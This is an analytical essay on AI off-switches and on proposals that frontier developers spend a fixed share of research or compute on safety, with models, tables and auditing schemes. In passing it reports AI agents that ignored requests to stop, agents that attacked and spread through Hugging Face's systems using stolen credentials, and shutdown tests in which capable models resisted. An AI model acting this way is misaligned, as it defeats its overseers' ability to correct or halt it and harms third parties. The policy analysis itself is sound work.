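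All these requests relied on the agent's cooperation. If an operator asked 10,000 agents to stop and 3.6 percent did not comply, 360 would still be running. The operator would then need a switch outside the agents' reach, such as one that ends their processes or cuts off their access to the model. Operators are less likely to need that switch if a model complies with requests to stop, but they must still have one available.

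### When to pause, and what a switch cannot reach

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its rules for stopping work. Staff paged about one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring tools are designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Work could therefore continue for about an hour after detection.

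The main improvement is that uncertainty now leads to a pause. In June, staff let the test continue after an alarm, but under the new rule they would need a good reason to do so. An hour would also have been fast enough to make a difference in July, when the agents took many hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, though more capable agents might need much less time.

The rule works only if the monitors detect the problem and rate it as severe. If nearly every alert is false, responders may tire of them and start dismissing them as casually as tired programmers approve an agent's requests. Each mistaken pause leaves expensive chips idle, which will add some pressure to dismiss alerts. OpenAI is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. That would remove the delay, but no one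 would have the chance to recognise a false alarm first.

Stopping a model does not stop the programs it has left on other machines. During the July attack, one agent wrote on the message board that another agent's programs were still running on many of Hugging Face's servers and interfering with its work, and that requests to pause them had gone unanswered. Ending the run at OpenAI would not by itself have removed such programs or cancelled the stolen credentials. A plan for switching off an agent therefore has to include finding and cleaning up what it has left elsewhere.

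An off switch also affects only the copies its owner controls. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that did most of the damage, which helps only if no copy has left the company.

Published weights make this situation permanent, because everyone who downloads a model can switch off their own copy but nobody can switch off all of them. In Biyani and colleagues' tests with signatures, the three models that most often failed to stop, from Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, all had published weights. Their developers can train better versions and encourage people to use them, but they cannot recall the copies people already have.

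## The proposal to reserve a fixed share of AI research for safety

Developers need to learn why models misbehave to make the next ones safer, but this research takes money, chips and staff that they could use to build more capable models. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar propose a law requiring frontier companies to spend a fixed share of their research and development (R&D) budgets on safety, and they suggest a minimum of 20 percent. The companies would also have to publish important findings to a government working group, so that the group could track and share progress.

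The book gives 20 percent as an example rather than a calculated figure, and summaries of the book often omit it. The book also does not define which companies are at the frontier. The Apollo-style programme in the same passage, as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, is for "AI safety and biosafety", so the rule might cover biotechnology companies as well as AI developers.

### Calls for a third

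In October 2023, scientists from China, the United States, Britain, Canada and Europe met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In a joint statement included in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they called on leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI R&D to safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The signatories wanted governments to require registration and outside audits for the most advanced models, but asked only for a commitment on spending.

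The same month, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others circulated a paper that was later published in *Science*. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, they too proposed a minimum of one third of AI R&D spending, but theirs was to cover ethical use as well as safety. "Ethical use" could include a lot of work unrelated to keeping control of a capable system, so their third may not fund more work on control than Suleyman's fifth.

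### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

One company did promise a share. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power.)

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left, the company disbanded it and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but one of the departing leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, puts the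 team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and nearly all of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team. The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's compute grows fivefold, 20 percent of the old amount is 4 percent of the new one. A law would need to specify both the compute from which the share is calculated and the period over which the company must provide it.

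A later 20 percent figure from OpenAI is easy to confuse with the pledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* on the extra compute used to monitor models while they work. That compute runs a safeguard and need not support any research.

### Minimums for safety and limits on capability research

The newer proposals mostly concern compute, and some limit capability research (research meant to make AI systems more able) instead of setting a minimum for safety research.

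AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, includes a plan to require leading companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. By default, a company would have to publish the code and results of everything it ran on the safety share. It could still use that share for capability experiments, but it would pay the full cost while its competitors got the results for free.

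If companies have to publish their safety experiments, they may keep their newest methods out of them, and may then learn less about the safety of their newest models. AI Futures Project would start with a minimum share of about 5 percent, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability. It would raise the minimum once the arrangement seemed to work.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose cutting the share of compute that goes to capability research. Companies would regularly publish reports on how they used their chips, and outside auditors would check them. In the plan's main example, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development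 needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was checking.

A required minimum share for safety research guarantees that some gets done, but capability research can still grow as fast as the company's budget. A cap limits capability research, but a company can comply by selling more of its compute to customers instead of doing more safety research.

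Neither holds back the absolute amount of capability research for long if total compute keeps growing. If compute doubled every six months, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on it recently grew, capability research cut from 66 to 20 percent of the total would return to its old size in about ten months. It would still be less than a third of what it would have been without the cap.

Both rules also tempt companies to describe capability work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think it is much better to count a harmless project as capability research than to leave a project that advances capabilities out of the cap. That makes the cap harder to evade, but safety research that also advances capabilities may then count against the company's allowance for capability research.

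A cap on frontier AI R&D may be closer to becoming law than a minimum share for safety research. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would limit the share of compute that very large developers can use for frontier AI R&D, starting in April 2027. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such R&D in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

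The White House has asked for less than this proposal would require. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord there on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". As Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

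| Proposal or pledge | Size | Share of what | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023 | at least 20% for safety | R&D budgets of frontier companies | law |
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2023 | at least a third for safety and ethical use | AI R&D budgets | appeal |
| Chinese and Western scientists, 2023 | at least a third for safety | leading developers' AI R&D | appeal for a commitment |
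| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% for safety | compute secured by July 2023, over four years | company's promise |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 5% for safety at first, later perhaps 25% | all compute | law, with auditors |
| Dean and Larsen, 2026 | capability research cut to 20%, in an example | all compute | audited public accounts |

None of these figures comes from an estimate of how much safety research developers need. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) comes closest to deriving one. It gets 25 percent by taking the midpoint of the 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs that often goes to safety. (ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable a model is.) The comparison suggests that an industry can survive spending that much on safety, but it is weak evidence about AI, where nobody yet has a proven design to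 spend the money on.

### What a 20 percent share would take from other research

Suppose a company spends 6 percent of its research budget on safety, roughly the share that Anthropic estimated for its own research compute in one week of 2026. If the budget is fixed, raising safety's share to 20 percent cuts spending on other research by about 15 percent, from 94 percent of the budget to 80 percent.

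The company could instead keep spending 94 on other research and increase its total budget. The 94 would then have to be 80 percent of the new budget, so the total would be 94 ÷ 0.8 = 117.5. Safety would get 23.5, almost four times as much as before.

| Required safety share | Other research, if the budget stays at 100 | Change in other research | Budget needed to keep other research at 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
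| 20% | 80.0 | −15% | 117.5 |
| 25% | 75.0 | −20% | 125.3 |
| One third | 66.7 | −29% | 141.0 |

So a floor slows capability research slightly, and only if the company cannot raise its budget. Suleyman's proposal would let a company meet the floor with or without raising its budget. Because the floor is a percentage rather than an amount, a company could also comply by cutting other research without adding any safety work, though no leading company is likely to do so. With safety still at 6, the share would reach 20 percent once the whole budget had shrunk to 30.

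### Why companies might spend too little

The economic case for a legal minimum has four premises:

1. Developers bear only part of the harm their systems might do, so they spend too little on preventing it.
2. Competition punishes a company that spends more on safety than its rivals.
3. A rule that binds all the competitors removes this penalty.
4. More money for safety research makes AI safer.

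A developer may spend too little on safety when others bear much of the harm. Suppose $1 billion of safety research would prevent $3 billion of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 20 percent. The research would save the developer only $600 million, so it would lose money by funding it, even though everyone together would be $2 billion better off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem with unverified AI agents, where the firms that deploy them keep the gains while society bears the risk. In the attack on Hugging Face, too, some of the damage from OpenAI's tests fell on a company that had no part in them.

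The best reply is that customers also want safety and will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which businesses that use an AI system bear costs when it goes wrong, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. If customers in the example bear another 30 percent of the harm, and the provider can recover all of that through higher prices, the research is worth $1.5 billion to the provider, which will pay for it without any law. In the paper's model, competition among the businesses using AI also generally leads to more investment in safety.

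This reply seems right about an agent that deletes a customer's files. It is weaker when the victim is a stranger, as Hugging Face was, because the customer doesn't have to pay for the damage. It is weakest for a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage. The reply therefore weakens the case for making companies fund reliability research, but only slightly weakens the case for research on losing control of AI systems.

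### Whether a common rule ends the race

Suppose two companies each split a research budget of 100 between safety and other research, and each one's chance of reaching a valuable breakthrough first is proportional to its spending on other research. If both spend 6 on safety, each has a 50 percent chance. If only one raises its safety spending to 20, its chance falls to 80 ÷ (80 + 94), or about 46 percent. If a law requires both to spend 20, each has a 50 percent chance again, and both do more safety research than before.

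*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another paper by Gan, lists models that support this worry. In one, by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. In another, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed.

But racing may not be the whole explanation, or even most of it. Gan's paper splits the problem into three parts: impatience for later rewards, harm to others, and the contest itself. A company with no rivals would still have the first two. A shared danger can also discourage racing, since a disaster would hurt the winner too. The paper describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Slowing down is harder to sustain in the model if the firms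 can hide their capabilities from each other.

A common rule also has to cover the competitors that matter. If a third company, abroad and outside the law, still spends 94 on other research, the two companies under the law each have a chance of about 31 percent and the outsider has 37 percent, where all three had 33 before. This disadvantage is small with a 20 percent floor, but it grows with the required share. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for a rival that is following closely, but not for one that has caught up.

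Even among companies covered by the law, a fixed percentage would burden some more than others. If the required share were 20 percent and research budgets stayed the same, a company that already spends 15 percent on safety would have to cut its other research by about 6 percent, while one that spends 6 percent would have to cut it by about 15 percent. Rivals that have spent less on safety may consider this unfair, but it is arguably an advantage of the rule, because the more careful company gains ground.

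### Whether more money buys more safety

Some evidence suggests that a lack of money, or at least of compute, can hold safety research back. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips had stymied the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas. AI Futures Project notes that some lines of safety research need a lot of compute.

Tripling the budget for safety research might not triple the results, because a company might run out of good ideas, or of people able to test them, well before it ran out of chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown in deciding how fast AI development should go, and I know of no reliable measurement of that productivity.

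### Gan's model of a safety share

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled the effect of a larger safety share under one set of assumptions. The model covers a single AI company during a dangerous period that starts when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months and is split between capability research (50 percent), safety research (5 percent) and customers (45 percent).

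The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of it builds up with every month that a capable system is running, and part comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both:

danger per month = (danger from running the system + danger from each step × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Each month, *S* grows by

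0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5))

where *s* is the safety share in percent. Half of the learning at the usual 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns something just from studying the models it has released. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent, for example, makes the company learn only 1.5 times as fast. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

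At full speed this probability is 75 percent, an input that Gan took from a worked example by AI Futures Project. Gan chose the 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40 percent, the figure given in the same example for a strict system of risk limits. The model assumes that safety research works and calculates what follows, so its results cannot be evidence for that assumption.

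Gan then lets a regulator raise the safety share, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have had during the period. The table shows the results when all the extra compute comes from customers. Gan does not report results for the two 20 percent rules, but the same equations give approximate ones.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Services customers lose | Probability of catastrophe |
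|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0% | 75% |
| Safety gets 20% of research compute | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 9% | 61% |
| Largest constant share within the limit | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 58% |
| Safety gets 20% of all compute | 50% | 20% | 30% | 18% | 51% |
| Safety share starts high, then falls | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 11.5% | 51% |

The two 20 percent rules differ by about 10 percentage points only because one applies to research compute and the other to all compute. Suleyman's version, a share of R&D budgets, is closer to the weaker rule, which applies only to research compute.

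A constant share also uses compute less effectively than one that starts high and falls. In the last row, safety research gets more than a third of compute at first and drops to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This does as well as a constant 20 percent of all compute, and customers give up much less. Knowledge gained early protects against all the danger that comes later, and customers lose little early on because the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. AI Futures Project and ptd would both raise the share over time instead. AI Futures Project wants to learn whether the rule can be enforced before much depends on it, but in Gan's model the delay makes the results much worse.

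### Who should give up the compute

The company could also take the extra compute from capability research. Progress would then slow, giving safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. The slowdown would also prolong exposure to the systems already running and make customers wait longer for better models.

In the model, research speed depends on the square root of compute, so the 15 percent cut from the earlier example slows research by only about 8 percent. Over the 18 months, this causes a delay of roughly one month.

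Whether compute for safety research should come from serving customers or from capability research depends mostly on what happens to the research chips when the dangerous period ends. If they can all switch to serving customers immediately, finishing early is valuable, and the compute for safety should come from customer service until then. If they cannot, part of it should come from capability research. The best rule with constant shares then gives capability research 40.7 percent of compute and safety 14.3 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 55 percent.

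Gan's answer changes again if capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute, because trimming such a large share causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's own everyday use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

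### How far the results depend on the assumptions

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the rule that starts high lowers it to 14 percent. The proportional benefit is larger than in the 75 percent case, and Gan's conclusion about who should pay stays the same.

The productivity of safety research matters far more. Gan tested a constant safety share of 14.5 percent under 13 sets of assumptions, while keeping the underlying danger fixed. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main case, the larger share reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9 percent at full speed to 96.8 percent. If it is one and a half times as productive, the probability falls from 51 to 31 percent. The main case also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. If the danger continues at its final level, declining only as knowledge grows,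 the probability of catastrophe stays above 99 percent even with the larger share.

The model also includes only one company, and represents competition from a rival only by limiting any delay to 12 months. It assumes that the regulator can see exactly how the company uses its compute. The model therefore offers some evidence about how large the share should be and when it should apply, but none about whether competing companies would keep to a common rule.

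Finally, safety research may also make AI more capable. Work that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, also makes it a better research assistant. Gan models this by assuming that a unit of compute spent on safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. New capabilities then arrive sooner, which gives the company less time to learn how to control them.

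If safety research also advances capability, the probability of catastrophe under the 14.5 percent rule rises only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But better models also arrive sooner, so customers lose less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who had known this could have required a larger safety share for the same loss to customers, reducing the probability of catastrophe to about 53 percent. Within the model, it is therefore more valuable to find out whether safety research also advances capability than whether it is unusually unproductive.

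## What counts as safety research, and how a share would be measured

A law that reserved a fifth of research for safety would have to define safety research and give somebody a way to check the companies' figures. Suleyman and Bhaskar offer neither a definition nor a way to check. Depending on the definition, one company could report anything from 6 to 23 percent for the same work.

### Definitions and hard cases

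The simplest definition of safety research is research meant to stop AI systems from causing harm. But a company knows the purpose of its research much better than a regulator does, and many projects have several purposes.

Stricter definitions classify research by its effect. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) would limit the term "safety research" to research goals that are measurably separate from general gains in capability. Dean and Larsen go further and count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer.

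Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs, usually by examining the numbers inside it. It might reveal that a model is hiding something, so it easily counts as safety research if research is classified by purpose. But understanding a model better may also help engineers build a better one, and it is hard to know beforehand which findings will help with that.

Training a model to follow instructions is harder to classify. A coding agent that reliably stays out of the payroll folder when told to is safer, but it is also a better product, so the company would do most of this training without any law. The training might qualify by purpose, but it fails both of the stricter tests.

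Filters against misuse are separate programs that block dangerous requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. They don't make the model more capable, but running them is not research. If a company could count the cost of running filters towards its research share, it could raise that share just by serving more customers. Dean and Larsen put filters in a separate category. In their invented example, filters take 4 percent of a company's computing power, as much as all the research that does not advance capability, so counting them would double the figure.

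Developers need tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers, to decide which safeguards a model requires. But a set of hard tasks with automatic scoring is also good material for training models, and repeating an old test on each new model is closer to quality control than research.

Sandbox engineering has a similar problem. Sandboxes contain agents, but DeepSeek also uses its hundreds of thousands of sandboxes to train them. Securing a model's weights protects the public from a thief who might remove its safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. Much of that security consists of guards, shielded rooms and special hardware, which would add little to a safety share measured by computing power but could make up a large part of one measured by spending.

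If the aim is to pay for new knowledge, the law should probably exclude running filters and most security work, even if they are necessary. Research that improves both safety and capability is harder to deal with. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, a project that made models much safer and slightly more capable would earn no credit, so a company with a quota to fill would do better to choose a less useful project that didn't make models more capable.

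Their rule makes more sense for its original purpose of limiting capability research. A limit requires only a definition of capability research, but a minimum share for safety requires a definition of safety research, and some work is neither. For example, a company could redesign its app without making its models safer or more capable.

AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with other work, and expects regulators to know too little to separate the two. It would therefore have companies publish the research they do with their safety share. Auditors would then mostly check that the work had been published, which is much easier than deciding how much of it counts as safety. A company could withhold code that revealed a model's design, and could ask the auditors for further exceptions case by case. It could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to outside safety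 nonprofits.

### Safetywashing

Safety and capability are hard to separate partly because a more capable model makes fewer accidental mistakes, though it can also do more harm if misused. They are also hard to separate because developers often train models to give the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers from a more capable assistant. Ren and colleagues contrast this with ordinary computing, where speed and security are easier to tell apart.

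Safety research could also advance capability substantially. AI Futures Project assumes, but has not measured, that spending 25 percent of a company's computing power on safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research. Its plan leaves only 5 percent for capability research, so this side effect would double the effective amount.

Ren and colleagues did measure something related: whether benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers use for safety really track general ability. Their method has three steps:

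1. Collect the scores of many language models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The main results use 26 chat models.
2. Put the tests on a common scale, and find the weighted combination of them on which the models differ most. A model's result on this combination is its capability score. Among the chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation across the tests.
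3. Rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it is

1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 90 percent. Unrelated rankings give about zero, and opposite rankings give −100 percent.

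MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions graded by other AI models, had a correlation of 78.7 percent with capability. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers, had 62.1 percent. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent. A company could therefore raise its scores on these "alignment" benchmarks by training a bigger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

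They also found that many other safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability, and they had trouble predicting which ones would be independent of it. They therefore recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark also report this correlation.

This is good evidence against giving a company credit for higher scores on such tests, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how good a model's answers are, which has little to do with whether an agent would attack another company to finish a task. Ren and colleagues accept that these benchmarks fail to capture any dangerous behaviour that persists as models improve. They also compared finished models, all from 2024 or earlier, rather than research projects.

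Later experiments suggest that some safety problems do not go away as models improve. In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown tests, the most capable models resisted most often. Scores on a benchmark for that behaviour might well have correlated negatively with capability. Safety research seems most needed on problems that get worse as models become more capable.

A regulator could use the correlation test to reject some claims of progress, but not to approve projects. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero. A project to improve a sandbox may also have no benchmark to test.

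### Money, computing power or staff

Suleyman and Bhaskar's rule applies to research budgets, and a draft federal bill by the policy analyst Dean Ball shows how a law might define one. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) counts spending that US accounting rules recognise and that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, including data, staff and contractors but not general overheads. The bill uses the total only to decide which developers must publish a safety framework. It also counts spending by companies under common control, so a developer could not avoid this requirement by moving its research to a subsidiary.

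Accountants already check figures of this kind, which is a big advantage. But the word "predominantly" makes the count all or nothing. A data purchase that is 60 percent for frontier research would presumably count in full, while one that is 40 percent would not count at all. Spending also depends on prices, not just effort. If a company doubled the pay of its safety researchers, its safety share would rise without any extra research.

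Most of the newer proposals measure the share in computing power. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are physical objects, and software can record which job each one runs.

Auditors would still have to measure the total carefully. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the computing power a developer uses from what it owns, because some developers mainly rent from other companies. A law that counted only the chips a developer owns could miss most of its research. Auditors would also have to convert the computing power of different chips into a common unit and decide how to treat idle ones.

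Measuring by computing power can also understate the work on safety. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic says that safety research often needs much less computing power than training a frontier model does. A company might do excellent safety research with a small share of its computing power. If the law required a larger share, the company could comply by running its safety experiments on a needlessly large scale.

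Measuring safety research as a share of staff would capture work that depends more on people than on chips, but companies can easily change job titles. A large team may also lack the resources to do its work, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did. Headcount also misses research done by AI, which is a growing share of the total. Anthropic estimates that its model led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Staff share could therefore overstate the safety effort if, for example, a safety team had 15 percent of the staff but only 2 percent of the AI agents.

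Computing power, spending and staff numbers are each unreliable alone as measures of the share of research that goes to safety. Computing power is probably the best main measure for work that needs many chips, with spending and staff numbers as checks, because a company would find it harder to inflate all three at once.

### One company, four shares

Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research. Alignment gets 6, dangerous-capability tests 5, misuse filters 4 and instruction-following 8. The other 77 go to everything else. The table adds one category at a time, with research taken to be half of the company's total computing.

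| What counts as safety | Share of research computing | Share of all computing | Units to move to reach 20% of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 6% | 3% | 14 |
| Also dangerous-capability tests | 11% | 5.5% | 9 |
| Also misuse filters | 15% | 7.5% | 5 |
| Also instruction-following | 23% | 11.5% | 0 |

The company already complies with a 20 percent rule under the broadest definition of safety research, but would have to more than triple its safety research under the narrowest. If the rule applied to all computing, the company would need 40 units for safety and would fall 17 short even under the broadest definition. Lawmakers debating whether to require 20 or 25 percent could easily miss that the definitions make a bigger difference.

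Partial credit for mixed work would be fairer than counting all or none of it, but the result would depend on fine judgments. If the auditor counted four of the eight units of instruction-following work, the company would reach 19 percent and break the law, but with five units it would comply.

AI Futures Project suggests an alternative to mandatory publication for safety research that also produces capability insights. Auditors would confirm that the computing power went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using those insights in its own frontier models. The regulator would adjust the minimum according to those gains. This avoids splitting each project into parts, but the auditors would still have to estimate the value of unused ideas.

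### What Anthropic measured

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures, including how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20. According to IT之家, safety's share was about 12 percent when counting only AI-driven research work.

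Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. It excludes work that advances both safety and capability, and the computing power used to run Anthropic's safety classifiers (filters of the kind described above). The method is therefore close to the narrowest definition in the worked example. The share could be much higher under a broader definition, but readers cannot tell from the published percentage how much higher it would be.

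A single week is also a small sample. If a company normally uses 6 of 100 units for safety, and a new training run adds 50 units one week, the share falls to 4 percent even though safety researchers still have their 6 units. A legal minimum would need to use an average over several months, because companies could otherwise schedule their training runs around the measurement.

The 6 percent is also hard to convert into a share of all Anthropic's computing, because the accounts Gan used do not separate research from free users and everyday internal work. If research took between half and three quarters of the total, safety research would be about 3 to 4.5 percent of the total.

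No other leading developer seems to have published a comparable figure. Epoch AI, an outside organization, estimates how much computing power OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Anthropic use for research and for running their models. These estimates could help check the total used to calculate a safety share, but they do not separate safety research from other research.

Anthropic treats its measures as prototypes and recognises that comparisons between companies would need a common method and independent checks. It plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk-assessment teams have.

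Giving evaluators access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Records of computing use would raise the same problem, because rivals could learn a lot from a list of a company's experiments. The public would probably see only a percentage and have to trust that the auditor had measured it correctly.

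### Verified disclosure of computing use

In November 2026, researchers connected with AI Futures Project proposed a more systematic approach called verified compute allocation disclosure. It would produce the audited reports that Dean and Larsen's cap depends on, ideally with government support. According to Lifland, the auditors must confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no other chips.

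Dean and Larsen describe the records a company would keep. Every job would go into a database with the number of chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. Other details would depend on the kind of job:

- For research, the database would record the job's owner, its code and data, any agents or further jobs it started, and the agent that started it, if there was one.
- For customers' use of a model, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the material later fed into training. It would also keep the conversation, unless the customer had an agreement that forbids this.
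- For the company's own use of its models, it would record similar details and a link to any research job that resulted.
- For monitoring, it would record the model doing the monitoring and the jobs it watched.

The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and estimate how much capacity was idle. AI models and people would together sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. If a company trains on its customers' conversations, the computing power used for those conversations counts as capability work. In Dean and Larsen's main example, this adds 2 percentage points to the 64 percent that capability research uses directly, for a total of 66 percent.

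Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks with the overall allocation, the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. At first, companies could include it in the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires. Dean and Larsen want to move it as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel with real penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check their own companies more carefully if a false figure could get them into trouble.

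Dean and Larsen argue that their proposal's basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. This is the proposal's best-known number, but it is their own estimate for a system nobody has yet tested under such pressure. They published the proposal quickly, without much confidence in any particular detail.

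An error of that size is tolerable for a rule that cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of all computing, but it is more serious for a small minimum safety share. If the error is 6 percentage points of all computing, a company that reported a safety share of 5 percent might be doing no safety research.

One of the two loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen is computing power outside the audited company. A developer could pay another firm to generate training data and buy back the results, which would inflate its safety share by leaving that work out of the total. If a company reports 20 units of safety research out of 100 but has another 50 units of capability work done elsewhere, its true share is 20 out of 150, or 13 percent. AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and would rely partly on interviewing and protecting whistleblowers.

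The other loophole is to classify capability work as something else. Staff who know which label their employer prefers may describe borderline projects to fit it, without lying outright. Executives could also deceive the auditors, and employees could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the company is not using either loophole.

They would also have each report describe perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as not advancing capability, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. Suppose the company has mislabelled 10 percent of that computing power. The chance that 30 independent picks include at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If readers recognise only half of the mislabelled projects from their descriptions, the chance of catching at least one falls to 79 percent, and if they recognise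 one in ten, it falls to 26 percent. Random checks are therefore likely to catch crude cheating, but they are much less effective when even experts could disagree about what a project is for.

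## Whether spending quotas work, and what could be required instead

No government has yet made AI companies spend a set share of their research on safety, so evidence about quotas has to come from other fields. India requires large firms to spend money on social causes, and China cuts taxes for firms that do enough research. The United States makes health insurers spend most of their premiums on medical care. The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, set aside part of its budget to study its own effects on society.

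A quota can fail in several ways. Companies might relabel existing spending as safety research, or pay for new research that is useless. Those already spending more than the minimum might cut back to it. The table gives a rough assessment of each rule on these points.

| Rule | Did spending rise? | Was it new? | Was it good? | Did the floor become a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
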